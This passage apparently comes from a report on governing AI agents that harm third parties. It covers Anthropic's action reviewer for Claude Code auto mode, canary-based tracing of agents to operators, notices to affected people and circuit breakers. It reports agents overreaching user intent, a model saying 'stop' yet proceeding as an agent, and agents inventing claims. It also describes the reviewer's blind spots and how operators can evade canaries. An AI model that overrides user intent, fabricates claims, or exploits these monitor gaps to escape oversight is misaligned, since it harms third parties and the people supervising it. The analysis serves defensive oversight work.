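They also expect existing payment systems to limit the damage from honest mistakes, because a bank can often reverse a purchase that exceeded the agent's authority. A reversal protects the buyer but may leave the seller with the cost of shipping. Apparent authority would put that risk on the buyer, who chose to use the agent.

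These rules protect people who do business with an agent. Scott Shambaugh and the gym customer had made no agreement with the agents that harmed them, so they would have to rely on other law, such as defamation or negligence.

### A second model that reviews actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model in everyday use that reviews another agent's actions before they run. A fast filter that leans towards blocking checks each action first. If it flags the action, the model reviews it again, this time with written reasoning. If the action is still blocked, the agent can try a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in total it has to stop and consult the user.

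Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases.

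Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among ordinary requests. They rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the reviewer blocked 89 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

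Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results on a harder test, with an 81 per cent miss rate across 128 scenarios in which it was unclear what the user had permitted. Many of the risky changes never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets an agent edit files within its project without review.

A separate reviewer can help even if it is no more capable than the agent. *SEAM* (2026) compared what models said about whether to proceed with harmful tasks to what the same models did as agents. GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" in 405 of 450 cases, but as an agent it went ahead in 164 of those 405.

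Review can prevent harm, mainly the kind caused by an agent's own overreach and mistakes. For example, an agent asked to "cancel my job" picked the job with the closest name, which might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic designed the reviewer to block such guesses, and some of its default rules cover changes to shared resources.

Review is much less effective against harm the user wants, because the reviewer usually treats the user's request as permission. An organisation can add rules that its users can't waive. For example, an employer could forbid agents to publish accusations against named people, though a malicious operator would not add such a rule.

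The reviewer also can't detect many of the claims an agent makes up. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Anthropic removed this material so that neither a planted instruction nor the agent's arguments could mislead the reviewer. But if an agent tells a venue that a rival offered £1,200, the reviewer can't check whether the figure came from an email or the agent invented it.

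### Tracing an agent to its owner

When an agent harms a stranger, the stranger has evidence of the harm, and the company that hosts the agent's model has the account details. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to connect the two. Suppose a shop is suffering from the price-monitoring agent's queries:

1. The shop reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
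2. That body has the shop add a *canary*, a distinctive piece of content such as an invented product code, to a page the agent will read. It records when the agent reads the page.
3. It asks model vendors to search their logs for the code within a short period around that time.
4. The vendor that finds a match can warn the account's owner, slow the account down or suspend it. It can also give the owner's details to the authorities if the law requires it.

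The researchers recovered every exact code they placed in a conversation when the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection. An evasive operator can destroy the codes by having software rewrite all incoming text before the model receives it. The researchers therefore also tested canaries made of several ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout. The authorised body secretly picks a few properties from a long list, and the vendor reports any session that contains enough of them.

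The table gives results with five properties, as percentages. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the whole list and tries to change every property on it.

| Setting and number needed for a match | Marked sessions found | After general rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (4 of 5) | 96.9 | 96.2 | 93.9 | 10.6 |
| Conversations (3 of 5) | 96.4 | 83.1 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
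| Hacking exercises (4 of 5) | 96.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 3.6 |

If 10,000 web sessions were active in the search period, a false-match rate of 10.6 per cent would produce about 1,060 innocent matches. Requiring six of seven properties would reduce this to about 23, but the search would then find only 76.7 per cent of marked sessions. The matches are only leads, and a vendor that suspended accounts without further investigation would punish many innocent people. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

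An operator could evade the search by discarding every conversation that contains enough of the listed properties to risk a match. But with nine properties and a threshold of six, this would throw away 84 per cent of ordinary conversations.

Tracing works only if the agent uses a hosted model, the vendor keeps logs and cooperates, and the canary reaches the model. A price monitor might extract prices with an ordinary script, and then the product code would never appear in the vendor's logs. Tracing also requires material that the agent is known to have read. In Shambaugh's case, his replies to the agent might have worked, since a canary can be any passage that is long enough and unique in the search period.

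This measure addresses harm by unknown operators, including malicious ones who have removed every rule. It usually comes too late to prevent the first harm, but suspending the account can prevent further harm. It also raises ρ, the probability of punishment, which gives other operators a reason to adopt their own rules.

### Notice and a way to object

Identifying the operator helps only if the affected person knows that something happened and can get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo studied how often public material about agents describes a process for this. They selected 46 research papers and 17 other documents, including technical documentation and governance frameworks. The sample isn't representative because they chose documents with enough detail to analyse. One main coder rated whether each document described various functions clearly, partially or not at all, and they report no independent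 check of those ratings.

Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly described effects on third parties, 40 described the agent's tools clearly, and 37 did so for its records. Only two clearly described how to undo an action's outside effects. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action, and it covered AI systems in general rather than a working agent.

Shi and DiFranzo conclude that affected people rarely get notice, standing to object or a reference number for the action. They didn't rate notice or standing separately, so their conclusion about those two is a judgement rather than a count. Operators may also have procedures they don't publish, and there is little reason to describe a complaints process in a research paper about an agent's abilities.

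The short notice that Shi and DiFranzo propose would identify the action that affected the person, who authorised it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. The person would not receive the full log, which could expose the user's private data. The operator would have to keep the relevant records long enough for someone to discover the problem and complain.

In the gym case, the gym would have to send the notice, because it has the other customer's contact details and Andrew's agent may not have them. The customer could then ask for the place back. Notice and complaint mostly help to repair harm, so they suit harms that someone can reverse or correct, such as a changed booking, a wrong decision or a false statement.

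Notifying someone can prevent harm if the action waits for their reply. Reid and colleagues suggest a *clearance period* before a transaction becomes final, so that the people responsible for an agent can intervene. If the gym held each waitlist removal for a day, the customer could object before losing their place. The delay would also slow every legitimate change, and neither notice nor delay helps someone the agent fails to warn.

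### Circuit breakers across organisations

Some harms build up from many agents' actions too quickly for individual complaints to stop them. A *circuit breaker* automatically slows or stops activity when a measurement passes a limit, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. Reid and colleagues describe a market where shopping agents all switch to the cheapest seller at once. That seller then raises its price, the agents all switch to the next one, and the cycle repeats. The host could detect the mass switching and temporarily limit how quickly agents may act.

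A circuit breaker addresses harm from the combined activity of many agents, which no single operator can see, such as a thousand agents booking tables at one restaurant. It acts only after the activity has become unusual, so it can't prevent all of the harm. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some limits secret so that agents can't stay just below them. A sudden rise in bookings may also come from real customers, and a breaker that reacts to volume alone would turn them away. It would also do nothing about two shops whose prices had already settled at a high level.

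An organisation can stop its own agents, and the host of a marketplace can stop all trading there. But on the open internet, a failure may spread through several marketplaces, tool directories and identity services, and nobody can halt them all. Some of the parts needed for a general halt exist, including trading halts, ways to withdraw faulty software from public directories, and teams that coordinate responses to security incidents. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the companies together to connect these parts. It is also unclear whether a company that triggered a general halt would be legally protected from claims over the business it interrupted.
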